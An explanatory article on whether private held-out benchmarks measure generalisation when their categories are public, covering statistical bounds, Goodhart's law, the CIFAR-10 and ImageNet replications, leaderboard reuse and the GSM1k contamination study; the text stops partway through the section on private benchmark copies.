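# Whether held-out test sets show generalisation when the tested categories are public

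## What a held-out test can prove and what it assumes

A held-out test set is a collection of questions that developers keep out of a machine-learning model's training and use only to measure the finished model. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the whole field as depending on the "one simple trick" of splitting data into a part for training and a part for testing. A benchmark is a test set, with a scoring rule, that many developers share to compare their models.

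Some benchmarks never publish their questions, so a model can't score well on them by reproducing answers from its training data. Their makers usually do publish the categories, which are the topics, task types or formats the questions are drawn from, such as school arithmetic or requests that would violate someone's privacy. A developer who knows the categories can prepare a model for them without seeing the questions. What a good score then shows about the model's ability to generalise depends on which situations the score is meant to cover.

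### Training, testing and overfitting

A machine-learning model is a program with many adjustable numerical settings. During training, an algorithm changes the settings until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. During testing, the settings stay fixed, and someone counts how often the model answers correctly. The two steps need different examples because a model can fit its training examples by storing them. A program that only stored questions with their answers would score 100% on those questions and be useless on any others. This failure is an example of overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur in new ones. Generalisation, in its basic sense, is success on examples that were not in the training data.

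*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a textbook by Hardt and Recht (2021), traces held-out testing to about 1960. Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs had collected 1,800 handwritten characters, the 26 capital letters and ten digits from each of 50 writers, and stored them on punch cards. Woody Bledsoe of Sandia Labs trained a recognition program on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, which may have been the first such split. The program got about 60% of the characters wrong. The test measured how well the program recognized characters from new writers, but it gave no evidence about new kinds of character, since all 36 appeared in both sets and Bledsoe knew them beforehand.

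### The guarantee behind the score

Suppose that a developer finishes a model, and that only afterwards someone draws *n* questions at random from a large source. The source can be an existing pool of questions, or a process that could go on producing them, such as a team of writers with fixed instructions. The model has a true accuracy *p* on that source, the share it would get right if it answered everything the source could produce. The test yields a measured accuracy *m*. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

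Probability that |*m* − *p*| ≥ ε is at most 2 · exp(−2*n*ε²)

Here ε is the size of the discrepancy and exp is the exponential function. To get a margin of error, one sets the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of being wrong that one is willing to accept, and solves for ε:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2*n*) )

*PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) applies the formula in this form to a model that its developers fixed before drawing the test data. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) = ln 40 ≈ 3.69. With 1,000 questions, the margin is √(3.69/2,000) ≈ 0.043, so the measured accuracy is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true accuracy, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, so the margin is 13.6 points with 100 questions and 1.4 points with 10,000.

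*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives a short proof, which assumes that the model is fixed and that the questions are independent draws from one source. Each question scores 1 for an error or 0 for a correct answer. Under these assumptions, the scores are also independent draws from one source, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average.

The observations must be independent. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the average of dependent observations need not approach the true value, however many there are. In an extreme case, a test that repeated one randomly chosen question 1,000 times would give a score of 0% or 100%, whatever the model's true accuracy. A test with fifty questions on each of 20 reading passages is a milder case. The model must also be independent of the draw of questions, which it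 no longer is if the developer has tuned it on earlier results from the same questions. Repeated testing needs its own, weaker bounds.

The proof does not depend on how the model was trained. Hardt and Recht write of the train-and-test method that "anything goes as far as training is concerned". Suppose the developer learns that a test will cover school arithmetic, hires teachers to write 100,000 arithmetic problems and trains the model on all of them. Someone else then draws 1,000 fresh questions from the test's own source. The margin is still 4.3 points, because the model is fixed and the draw is independent of it. If the model scores 95%, it can answer about 95% of questions from that source correctly. The score is not inflated as a claim about those questions, because the training raised the model's true accuracy on them.

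### Where the guarantee stops

The bound applies only to the source of the test questions. Hardt and Recht explain that generalisation in this statistical sense means doing well on more data from the same source. They use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits published in 1998, to illustrate how much the choice of source matters. In the original government data, the training digits came from about 2,000 employees of the US Census Bureau and the test digits from 500 high-school students. The creators of MNIST mixed the two groups before splitting them again. The original test measured whether a program trained on the employees' digits could read the students' digits, while the new one measured whether a program trained on the mixture could read more of the mixture. A Hoeffding margin can be calculated for either score, but neither margin covers the handwriting of a third group.

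Many benchmarks do not satisfy even the assumption of a random draw. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their questions, and 7.0% used it for all of them, while 12.3% used only material that was easy to obtain. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. If nobody has defined a pool of possible questions, "the same source" can only mean whatever the test's makers would have produced next.

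The source of a test's questions may be narrower than the category the test is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a US school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a test built from them would not predict accuracy on similar problems with larger numbers. A score can therefore fail to generalise within a category as well as between categories.

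### How far the score can overstate

Suppose the tested categories make up a quarter of what matters for some use of a model. The model is right 95% of the time in those categories and 60% of the time elsewhere. It will score about 95% on a private test with no leaks and plenty of questions, but its accuracy over everything that matters for that use is 0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 60% = 68.75%.

Sampling error does not cause this 26.25-point difference. Using a million questions instead of a thousand would cut the margin of error from 4.3 points to about 0.14, but the result would still centre on 95%.

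To put this generally, let *c* be the share of what matters that falls in the tested categories, as a number between 0 and 1. Let A_in be the model's accuracy in the tested categories and A_out its accuracy in the untested categories, those that matter for the claim but supply no questions. The true average is *c* · A_in + (1 − *c*) · A_out. The test reports A_in. Subtracting one from the other gives the overstatement:

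A_in − [*c* · A_in + (1 − *c*) · A_out] = (1 − *c*)(A_in − A_out)

The test score overstates the true average by the untested share multiplied by the drop in accuracy outside the tested categories. This overstatement is zero if the test covers everything that matters or if accuracy does not drop, and negative if the model does better on the untested part. The private test measures only accuracy inside the tested categories (A_in). If accuracy outside them (A_out) could be anything from 0% to 100%, a score of 95% on a quarter of what matters is compatible with a true average anywhere from 23.75% to 98.75%.

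Preparing a model for the published categories can change both A_in and A_out. Suppose the model started at 80% in the tested categories (A_in) and 60% elsewhere (A_out), and training for the test raised A_in to 95%. The true average then depends on how much of the improvement carried over to the untested categories.

| | A_in | A_out | True average | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preparation | 80% | 60% | 65% | 15 points |
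| After, nothing carries over | 95% | 60% | 68.75% | 26.25 points |
| After, half carries over | 95% | 67.5% | 74.4% | 20.6 points |
| After, everything carries over | 95% | 75% | 80% | 15 points |

If nothing carries over, the test score rises by 15 points while the true average rises by *c* times that, or 3.75. If everything carries over, the test is exactly as misleading as it was before the preparation. Much of the disagreement about published categories is about which of the last three rows describes real models, and the private score is the same in all three.

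The value of *c* for a given test depends on what the score is used to claim. A company that needs a model only for school arithmetic can set *c* at 1 for a good arithmetic test, and it would welcome the developer's preparation. Chollet (2019) likewise says in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that performance on a specific task is an appropriate measure if and only if that task is what the system is for. The problem arises when someone treats an arithmetic score as a measure of "mathematical reasoning".

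Psychologists call such an abstract quantity a construct. Nobody can measure it directly, so the evidence has to come from how different measurements relate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the two classical requirements. Several tests of one ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). Agreement between tests with different categories offers some indirect evidence about A_out, but this evidence is weaker if developers prepared for all of the tests at once, because the common preparation could itself produce the agreement.

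### Questions, scores and design

A test can influence a model by three routes, and a private test set closes only one of them reliably.

The most familiar way for a model to lose its independence from the test is contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in its training data. The Hoeffding guarantee then no longer applies. Keeping the questions secret prevents contamination for as long as they stay secret.

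Using past scores to choose a model also breaks the independence that the guarantee needs. A developer who tries many versions of a model on one test set and keeps whichever scores best will tend to keep versions that suit those particular questions. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can happen even if the developer never reads the questions.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from image recognition. The PACS benchmark contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Researchers train a model on three of these styles and test it on the fourth. One team compared several variants of its method by their average accuracy on the left-out styles, which ranged from 79.94% for the baseline to 82.91% for the best variant, and adopted the best. Its choice therefore relied on information about pictures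 that were meant to be unseen. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend using a test set about once per paper and replacing it from time to time. Organisers can also publish only a ranking, or add random noise to the scores, so that each result reveals less about the test set.

A test's design also includes what its makers want to measure, and in which categories and formats. Training on the test task means using knowledge of the kind of task in a test to train a model, without using the test questions. The arithmetic teachers described above did this. The model remains independent of the secret questions, so the guarantee still holds, but this training can raise A_in more than A_out.

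Writers on the subject do not always distinguish training on the test task from contamination. Bean and colleagues note that when a benchmark is popular, researchers gradually develop techniques suited to its task, and they describe the result as effectively contaminating the benchmark. The distinction matters because the same check does not detect every problem. A model that owes its score to leaked questions or to repeated selection on one test set should score lower on fresh questions of the same kind, but a model whose developer trained it on the test task should do just as well on them. Questions from other categories are needed to expose a weakness in the second model.

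### How much of the design is public

Test makers disclose quite different amounts when they make their categories public. At minimum, they publish the category names. A developer who knows only that a test includes privacy violations can collect material on privacy, but has to guess what a question looks like, how long it is and what counts as a good answer.

When a test's format and sample questions are public, a developer knows most of what to expect. The developer can write thousands of similar questions, or work out a general solution to the format and build it in. Chollet cites ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in human intelligence tests. Because the programmer knew the puzzle type, he could solve its abstract form and write the solution into the code. In Chollet's view, the developer has then passed the test, rather than the program. Intelligence tests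 for people assume that test-takers have not practised, a condition that is hard to enforce on developers.

The fullest disclosure gives developers access to the method or the people that produce the test questions. CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, two video-game benchmarks, tested programs on levels the programs had not played, but developers could use the software that generated those levels to make as much practice material as they liked. A developer would get much the same access by hiring the contractors who write a private test's questions to write more of them.

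Chollet offers a thought experiment about how little ability a system needs in that position. A table stores a huge number of situations, each with the right response, and handles any new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. Given unlimited practice data for any video game, the table could master that game. It would also pass a held-out test of new levels from the same generator, and Hoeffding's inequality would support the score as an estimate of its performance on that generator's levels. But the table would be unable to play a different game.

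More disclosure thus lets developers practise on material closer to the test's source, so the gap between A_in and A_out could be wider. Disclosure alone does not show that a gap has opened, since a developer may ignore the information or use it in ways that also help elsewhere. Complete secrecy does not solve the problem, because a reader who does not know the categories cannot estimate *c*.

### New to the system or new to its developer

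In the statistical sense, a model generalises if it can handle situations that were not in its training data. Chollet calls this system-centric generalisation. He contrasts it with developer-aware generalisation, which is success in situations that are new to both the system and its developer. This is the same as system-centric generalisation if the developer is counted as part of the system. It is stricter because the system gets no credit for knowledge that the developer put in.

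Chollet also grades generalisation by distance from what is already familiar:

- A program that plays tic-tac-toe by searching every continuation shows no generalisation, since nothing in the game is uncertain.
- Local generalisation, or robustness, is the ability to handle new examples from a known distribution, for a known task or set of tasks. A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs has it.
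- Broad generalisation, or flexibility, extends across a wide category of related tasks and includes situations that the creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a household robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee.
- Extreme generalisation reaches entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Writing in 2019, Chollet knew of it only in humans and possibly other intelligent species.

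A private test in published categories measures local, system-centric generalisation. Chollet draws this conclusion about tests on unseen game levels and about collections of language tasks such as GLUE, because developers know all the tasks in advance. He argues that adding more tasks does not help, since developers can practise for a long list too.

One could object that a secret question is new to the developer too. Whether that makes it a new situation depends on how situations are counted. For Chollet, a new instance of a familiar task is not a new situation, because the developer may already have supplied the means of solving it. That seems right for the table of stored responses. It is less clear for a broad category such as "mathematics", where two questions can have little in common and a secret question might require a method the developer never thought of. Chollet's reading becomes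 more convincing as the published categories get narrower.

Mucsányi and colleagues raise two further difficulties. Developers now start from models trained on enormous collections of text or images, and nobody can be certain that a given task was absent from them. Testing a model on an unfamiliar domain also makes the domain less unfamiliar, because the developer learns something about it from the result. They call this an unavoidable dilemma, but add that novelty may matter less at a very large scale. A face-recognition system trained on billions of people would seldom be shown a face that was new to it, and its users would be content. In the formula, a developer who prepares a model for almost everything raises A_out along with A_in, and the overstatement shrinks without any developer-aware generalisation. This is enough for someone who only wants reliable answers, but Chollet wants to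 know how the system will cope with something no one prepared it for. His ARC puzzles, from the same paper, were an attempt to test that.

### Goodhart's law

The worry about known categories is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. For a benchmark, the proxy is the score and the goal is the ability the score is supposed to indicate. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, all of which can affect a held-out test.

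*Regressional* Goodhart arises because any imperfect proxy is part signal and part noise, so selecting for a high value selects for both. Suppose 50 models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, take a 1,000-question test, and their chance errors are independent. The best score will average nearly 83%, purely by luck. This happens even if no one cheats, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable.

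In *extremal* Goodhart, a relationship that held over the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Among models not specially trained for a test, those that do well in the tested categories may well do better elsewhere too. But if that pattern comes entirely from models scoring between 50% and 80%, it would be a poor guide to a model that scores 95% after special training.

*Causal* Goodhart is the closest match to training on the test task. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher's pupils take two tests whose results are correlated, partly because of a general skill at taking tests. If the teacher trains that skill directly, one of the traits behind good results on both tests changes, and scores on one test are likely to predict scores on the other less well, though the pupils may be no worse off. In another version, the teacher alters the marks, which changes the measure but not what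 the pupils have learned. Contamination resembles this second version.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves people with their own goals. A test's makers may want to know which model is most capable or safest, while a developer may want first place in a published ranking. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the possibly apocryphal story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Rewarding high scores in named categories similarly gives developers a reason to produce exactly what the test counts.

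Goodhart's law does not imply that a targeted measure becomes worthless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak form, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed, and that a long tail of large discrepancies favours the harmful form. In the running example, a gain in the tested categories raises the true average by *c* times the gain, and a loss elsewhere lowers it by (1 − *c*) times the loss. If *c* is a quarter, a fall of 5 points in the untested categories cancels a rise of 15 points in the tested ones. Any larger fall leaves the model worse overall than before the preparation, even though its private score has risen from 80% to 95%.

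## Remade image tests: new pictures from the same published classes

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs, assembled in the late 2000s to train and test image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, including airplane, cat and truck, and the standard version of ImageNet has 1,000. The classes were public from the start. By 2018, researchers had spent almost ten years comparing models on the same test pictures and building on whichever scored best, so there was good reason to suspect adaptive overfitting.

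Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected about 2,000 new pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes and retested 30 models on them (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018). Their follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), added more models and a remake of the ImageNet test.

### Repeating the original procedure

The makers of CIFAR-10 took their pictures from Tiny Images, a set of 80 million thumbnails filed under roughly 75,000 search keywords. They paid students to pick out good examples of each class, then checked the students' choices. Recht and colleagues traced the CIFAR-10 pictures back to their keywords and drew new pictures from the most common ones, in the same proportions. The proportions mattered because the most common keyword in the airplane class was "stealth_bomber", so a new set full of airliners would have tested something different. One author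 selected pictures using the students' original instructions, and another checked the choices as the researchers had. The team removed near-duplicates of the old pictures and ran no classifier on the new ones until the set was complete.

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues gathered candidate pictures from the photo site Flickr, as the original makers had, and kept to those uploaded in a similar period. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to mark the pictures in grids of 48 that showed a given class. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who mark it. The grids also contained some original ImageNet pictures, so the team could measure the selection frequency of the old test set and choose new pictures to match. They took ten per class, or 10,000 in all.

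### The drop and the ranking

The 2019 study ranked at least 31 models on CIFAR-10 and at least 65 on ImageNet, from methods that predate modern neural networks to the best models of 2018. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed, as a few of them show:

| Test | Model | Old pictures | New pictures | Drop | Old rank | New rank |
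|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

A straight line describes the relation between old and new accuracy well:

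CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Both slopes are greater than 1, so each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old pictures went with more than one extra point on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, a rise from 90% to 95% on the old test corresponds to a rise from 79.4% to about 87.9% on the new one.

The best CIFAR-10 model led ResNet-110 by 4.9 points on the old pictures and by 10.3 points on the new ones. Adaptive overfitting should have produced the opposite pattern, because later models had been through more rounds of selection on the old test pictures and their scores should have been more inflated. If overfitting had accounted for all the progress, the newest models would have done no better than the oldest on the new pictures. If it had accounted for part of the progress, later models would have lost more accuracy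 than earlier ones and the slope would have been below 1.

The slope does not show that newer models cope better with harder pictures, however. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of the pattern, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Each classifier has a skill *s*, and the difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Accuracy is then

Φ( (*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

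where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied, the number inside the brackets falls by the same amount for every classifier. That costs few percentage points near 100% and many near 80%. Working backwards from the accuracies in the study's main table, the fall is between 0.42 and 0.47 for every CIFAR-10 model listed, and between 0.31 and 0.36 for every ImageNet model. The best CIFAR-10 models lost fewer points mostly because they had fewer errors to begin with. Still, a nearly uniform fall is hard to reconcile with overfitting that built up year after year.

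The check would miss overfitting if tuning on the old pictures had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, because neither the ranking nor the slope would show it. Ruling this out would require unused pictures from the original collection effort, and Recht and colleagues knew of none. They recommend that future test makers keep a "super hold-out", an extra test set that stays hidden for several years.

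### Slightly harder pictures

Chance can't explain the drop, since the 95% margin of error with 10,000 pictures is at most about one point. Recht and colleagues' leading explanation is that small differences in how people selected the pictures made the new ones harder. To see how much selection could matter, they assembled three correctly labelled ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates.

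| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of pictures changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the least and most accurate neural networks that came after AlexNet. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, average human accuracy was about the same on the old and new pictures, so the new ones may not have been harder for people.

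The first row of the table is puzzling because the old test's average selection frequency was 0.71, so by that measure the matched pictures should have been no harder than the originals. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the matching was biased because it selected pictures using noisy frequency estimates, each based on a limited number of workers. They measured the frequencies again and corrected for the bias, which left only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. A uniform inflation of the old scores could therefore explain much less of the drop than it first appeared.

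### What public classes leave untested

Developers had known the classes for years, had hundreds or thousands of labelled training pictures per class, and competed openly on the test. Even so, the models ranked in nearly the same order on the new pictures as on the old test. This is the strongest evidence for trusting a test with known categories, at least for comparing models within those categories. It is weaker evidence for trusting the scores, which changed by up to 15 points even though the class names, source and instructions stayed the same.

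Every new picture came from an existing class, so the remade tests measured accuracy inside the tested categories (A_in) again, not accuracy outside them (A_out). A CIFAR-10 classifier can only answer with one of its ten classes, so it would mislabel a bicycle, which isn't among them. Recht and colleagues cite a study by Kornblith and co-workers, who retrained ImageNet models on other image collections and found that the better ImageNet models usually did better there too. Some of the progress therefore seems to carry over to new classes, but only after the models have trained on examples of them.

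### How bad reuse could have been

Statistical theory allowed for a much worse outcome. Suppose developers test *k* models on the same *n* examples. If they fix all the models before seeing any score, the Hoeffding bound needs only a small correction, and the largest error is of order √(log *k* / *n*). If they can use earlier scores to design later models, the worst case is of order √(*k*/*n*). With 10,000 examples and 400 models, these errors are roughly 2 points and 20 points, ignoring constant factors. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out that a whole research field can reuse a test set in this second way, because each published model carries some information about the test set and later models inherit it.

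Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that reaches the worst case on a test with yes-or-no answers:

1. Submit *k* sheets of random answers and note their scores.
2. Keep the sheets that scored at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sheets gave.

Each kept sheet agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final sheet scores above 50% by an amount of order √(*k*/*n*) on the questions behind the leaderboard, and about 50% on any others.

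A well-meaning analyst can get a similar result by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated data with 10,000 variables and coin-flip labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The simulated analyst selected 500 variables that seemed to predict the label in both the training set and a held-out set of 10,000 examples, combined them into a classifier, and measured over 63% accuracy on the same held-out set.

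ImageNet may have fared better partly because it has many classes. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that with *m* equally likely classes, *k* models and *n* test examples, the worst-case bias is at most of the order of √(*k*/(*mn*)) or *k*/*n*, whichever is larger, apart from logarithmic factors. For 400 models and 10,000 examples, this gives about 6 points with ten classes and 4 points with 1,000, ignoring constants. They also attacked the ImageNet test directly, using an existing model's best guesses to narrow down the possible answers. Their best attack inflated accuracy by about 3 points after 5,000 queries on 50,000 pictures, where √(*k*/*n*) would be 32 points. They think an honest researcher is unlikely to carry out such an attack by accident.

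### Limiting the feedback

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout (2015) limits what each score reveals by placing an algorithm between the developer and the held-out data. The algorithm compares a model's results on the training and held-out data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer receives the held-out result with random noise added. The method draws on differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much any single data point can influence an answer. In the coin-flip simulation, it kept the reported accuracy within about 4 points of the truth. Hardt (2015) notes in *The reusable holdout* that the number of safe uses grows roughly with the square of the number of held-out examples.

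The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method for competitions, reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, a team can see at most about 100 improvements, however many models it submits, so the team learns little about the hidden answers. The worst-case error is of order (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3) for *k* submissions and *n* test examples. With 10,000 examples, that is about 8 points after 400 submissions and 10 points after 40,000. The bound for an ordinary leaderboard exceeds 100 points after 40,000 submissions. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality competition, the rankings barely changed, but there had been little overfitting to correct.

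Blum and Hardt add that researchers are in effect already following the Ladder if they use a test set only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best. Recht and colleagues consider this a possible reason why the image tests stayed reliable despite repeated use. Another possible reason is that developers trained similar kinds of model on the same pictures, which left them fewer ways to fit the peculiarities of the test. The experiments could not show which explanation was right.

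### Public and private leaderboards

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison than the remakes. It usually splits a competition's test set at random into two parts, so neither should be systematically harder. Teams see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and the private part decides the final ranking.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In nearly all of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the two scores rose together and stayed close. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest, public scores overstated private ones in one competition, by about a point. Small gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the best submissions,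 so some overfitting probably occurred. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its authors as "deeply surprised" that so much reuse had done so little harm.

Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the data evenly. Most of the others had very small test sets, one with just 90 public examples, and one had about 4,000 examples from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, warns that participants can easily overfit a public leaderboard, but its examples are the competitions with the biggest gaps.

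A competition that ended in November 2026 fell well below that minimum. Teams had to measure the thickness of a muscle, and the length and angle of its fibre bundles, in 309 ultrasound images, with 103 used for the public leaderboard and 206 for the private one. The score measured error, so lower was better. Kooklan (2026), in *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, analysed his own entry, which came 69th of 690. He examined 65 pairs of submissions that differed by a single change and checked whether the change moved the score in the same direction on both leaderboards.

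| Changes | Same direction on both leaderboards |
|---|---|
| Public effect of 0.01 or more | 23 of 29 |
| Public effect below 0.003 | 12 of 21 |
| Late corrections, of any size | 9 of 20 |

The late corrections Kooklan kept improved the public score by 0.00921 but worsened the private score by 0.00025. He estimates that a late correction had to change the public score by at least 0.011 to stand out from noise, and he had chosen most of them based on changes of 0.002 to 0.004. Larger improvements were often real. For example, correcting the proportions of the stored images improved both scores.

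This is one person's analysis of one entry, and the changes were not a random sample. It is still consistent with the Kaggle study, where the problems were also concentrated in small test sets, and with research that *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reviews, which found that gains from tuning failed to last, especially with about 1,000 observations or fewer. Kooklan's tuning wasted effort and made the public score misleading, but it barely harmed the model.

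### What changed with language models

The image results come from a time when most developers trained on the same fixed set of pictures. Developers of large language models choose their own training text, much of it from the web, and it may include published test questions. Contamination is therefore a likely cause of a drop in scores on fresh questions, and GSM1k, a remake of a school arithmetic test, was built to look for it. Developers can also add any amount of practice material in a test's known categories, so we can no longer assume the similarity between models that may have protected the image tests.

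The protection from having many classes can also be weaker. For a multiple-choice test with four options, *m* is 4, and Feldman and colleagues' bound for 400 models and 10,000 questions is about 10 points. Some newer private tests are also far smaller than the image tests. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 secret puzzles, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). At that ratio the worst-case bound gives no guarantee, and the organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

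## Private copies of public benchmarks: GSM1k, MCP-Atlas and GIM

GSM8k is a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By June 2024, developers were reporting accuracies above 95% on its test questions, which had been on the web for almost three years. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that produces training and test data, commissioned a private copy called GSM1k to find out how much of this success came from leaked questions.

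A private copy is an unpublished set of new questions that matches a public benchmark in topic, style and difficulty. The public-private gap is a model's score on the public questions minus its score on the private ones. This gap is hard to interpret unless the two sets are equally difficult. In the remade image tests, small differences in how people selected pictures changed accuracy by several points. Test makers can write new questions to match the old ones, as Scale AI did for GSM1k, or split one large batch into public and private sets, as in MCP-Atlas and GIM.

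### How Scale AI matched the problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how GSM1k was written. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and had to invent a new one of similar difficulty, without paraphrasing or using a chatbot. GSM8k includes a problem about how many pages James writes in a year if he sends two friends a 3-page letter twice a week, and GSM1k includes one about the price at which Lee must sell six shares, bought at $40 each, to make a $24 profit.

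The team estimated how many arithmetic steps each GSM8k problem takes and asked for new problems with the same mix of step counts. Other workers then solved every new problem without seeing its answer, and the team discarded any where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a further audit. Arithmetic with larger numbers is harder for language models, so the team also removed problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8k's. This left 1,205 problems, for which Scale AI had paid its workers about $180,000.

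Zhang and colleagues checked the match in three ways:

- They showed 19 people sets of four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem. These people picked out the new problem 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as possible. The average was 4.07 for GSM8k and 4.36 for GSM1k, so the new problems may be slightly easier.
- They tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained on text from before GSM8k existed. Both did about equally well on the two sets, but they answered only about 6% of the problems correctly or fewer, so this check could hardly have found a difference.

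### Which models dropped

Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models, giving each one five worked examples from GSM8k's training problems before every question. Of these models, 52 scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and 11 scored higher. Seventeen of the drops and two of the rises were larger than the usual 95% margin for chance. If the two sets had been equally hard for every model, one or two results in each direction would have passed that margin.

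| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop, final version | Drop, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Math-Shepherd | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Xwin-Math-13B | 66.0% | 59.6% | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 | 9.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.6 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.8% | 89.5% | 0.3 | 0.0 |
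| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −2.3 |

Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size and release. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly. The leading commercial models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop.

A model whose score dropped could still do more than repeat memorised answers. Phi-2 lost about 6 points but still solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

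Later papers often quote a drop of up to 13%, which comes from the first version of the paper (May 2024). In that version, Math-Shepherd, a mathematics model based on Mistral, fell by 13.4 points. The largest drop in the final version (November 2024) is 8.0 points. In between, the team reduced the set from 1,250 problems to 1,205 and raised the limit on answer length, because some models had reached it before finishing their reasoning. Math-Shepherd's scores then rose by 8.1 points on GSM8k and 14.3 on GSM1k.

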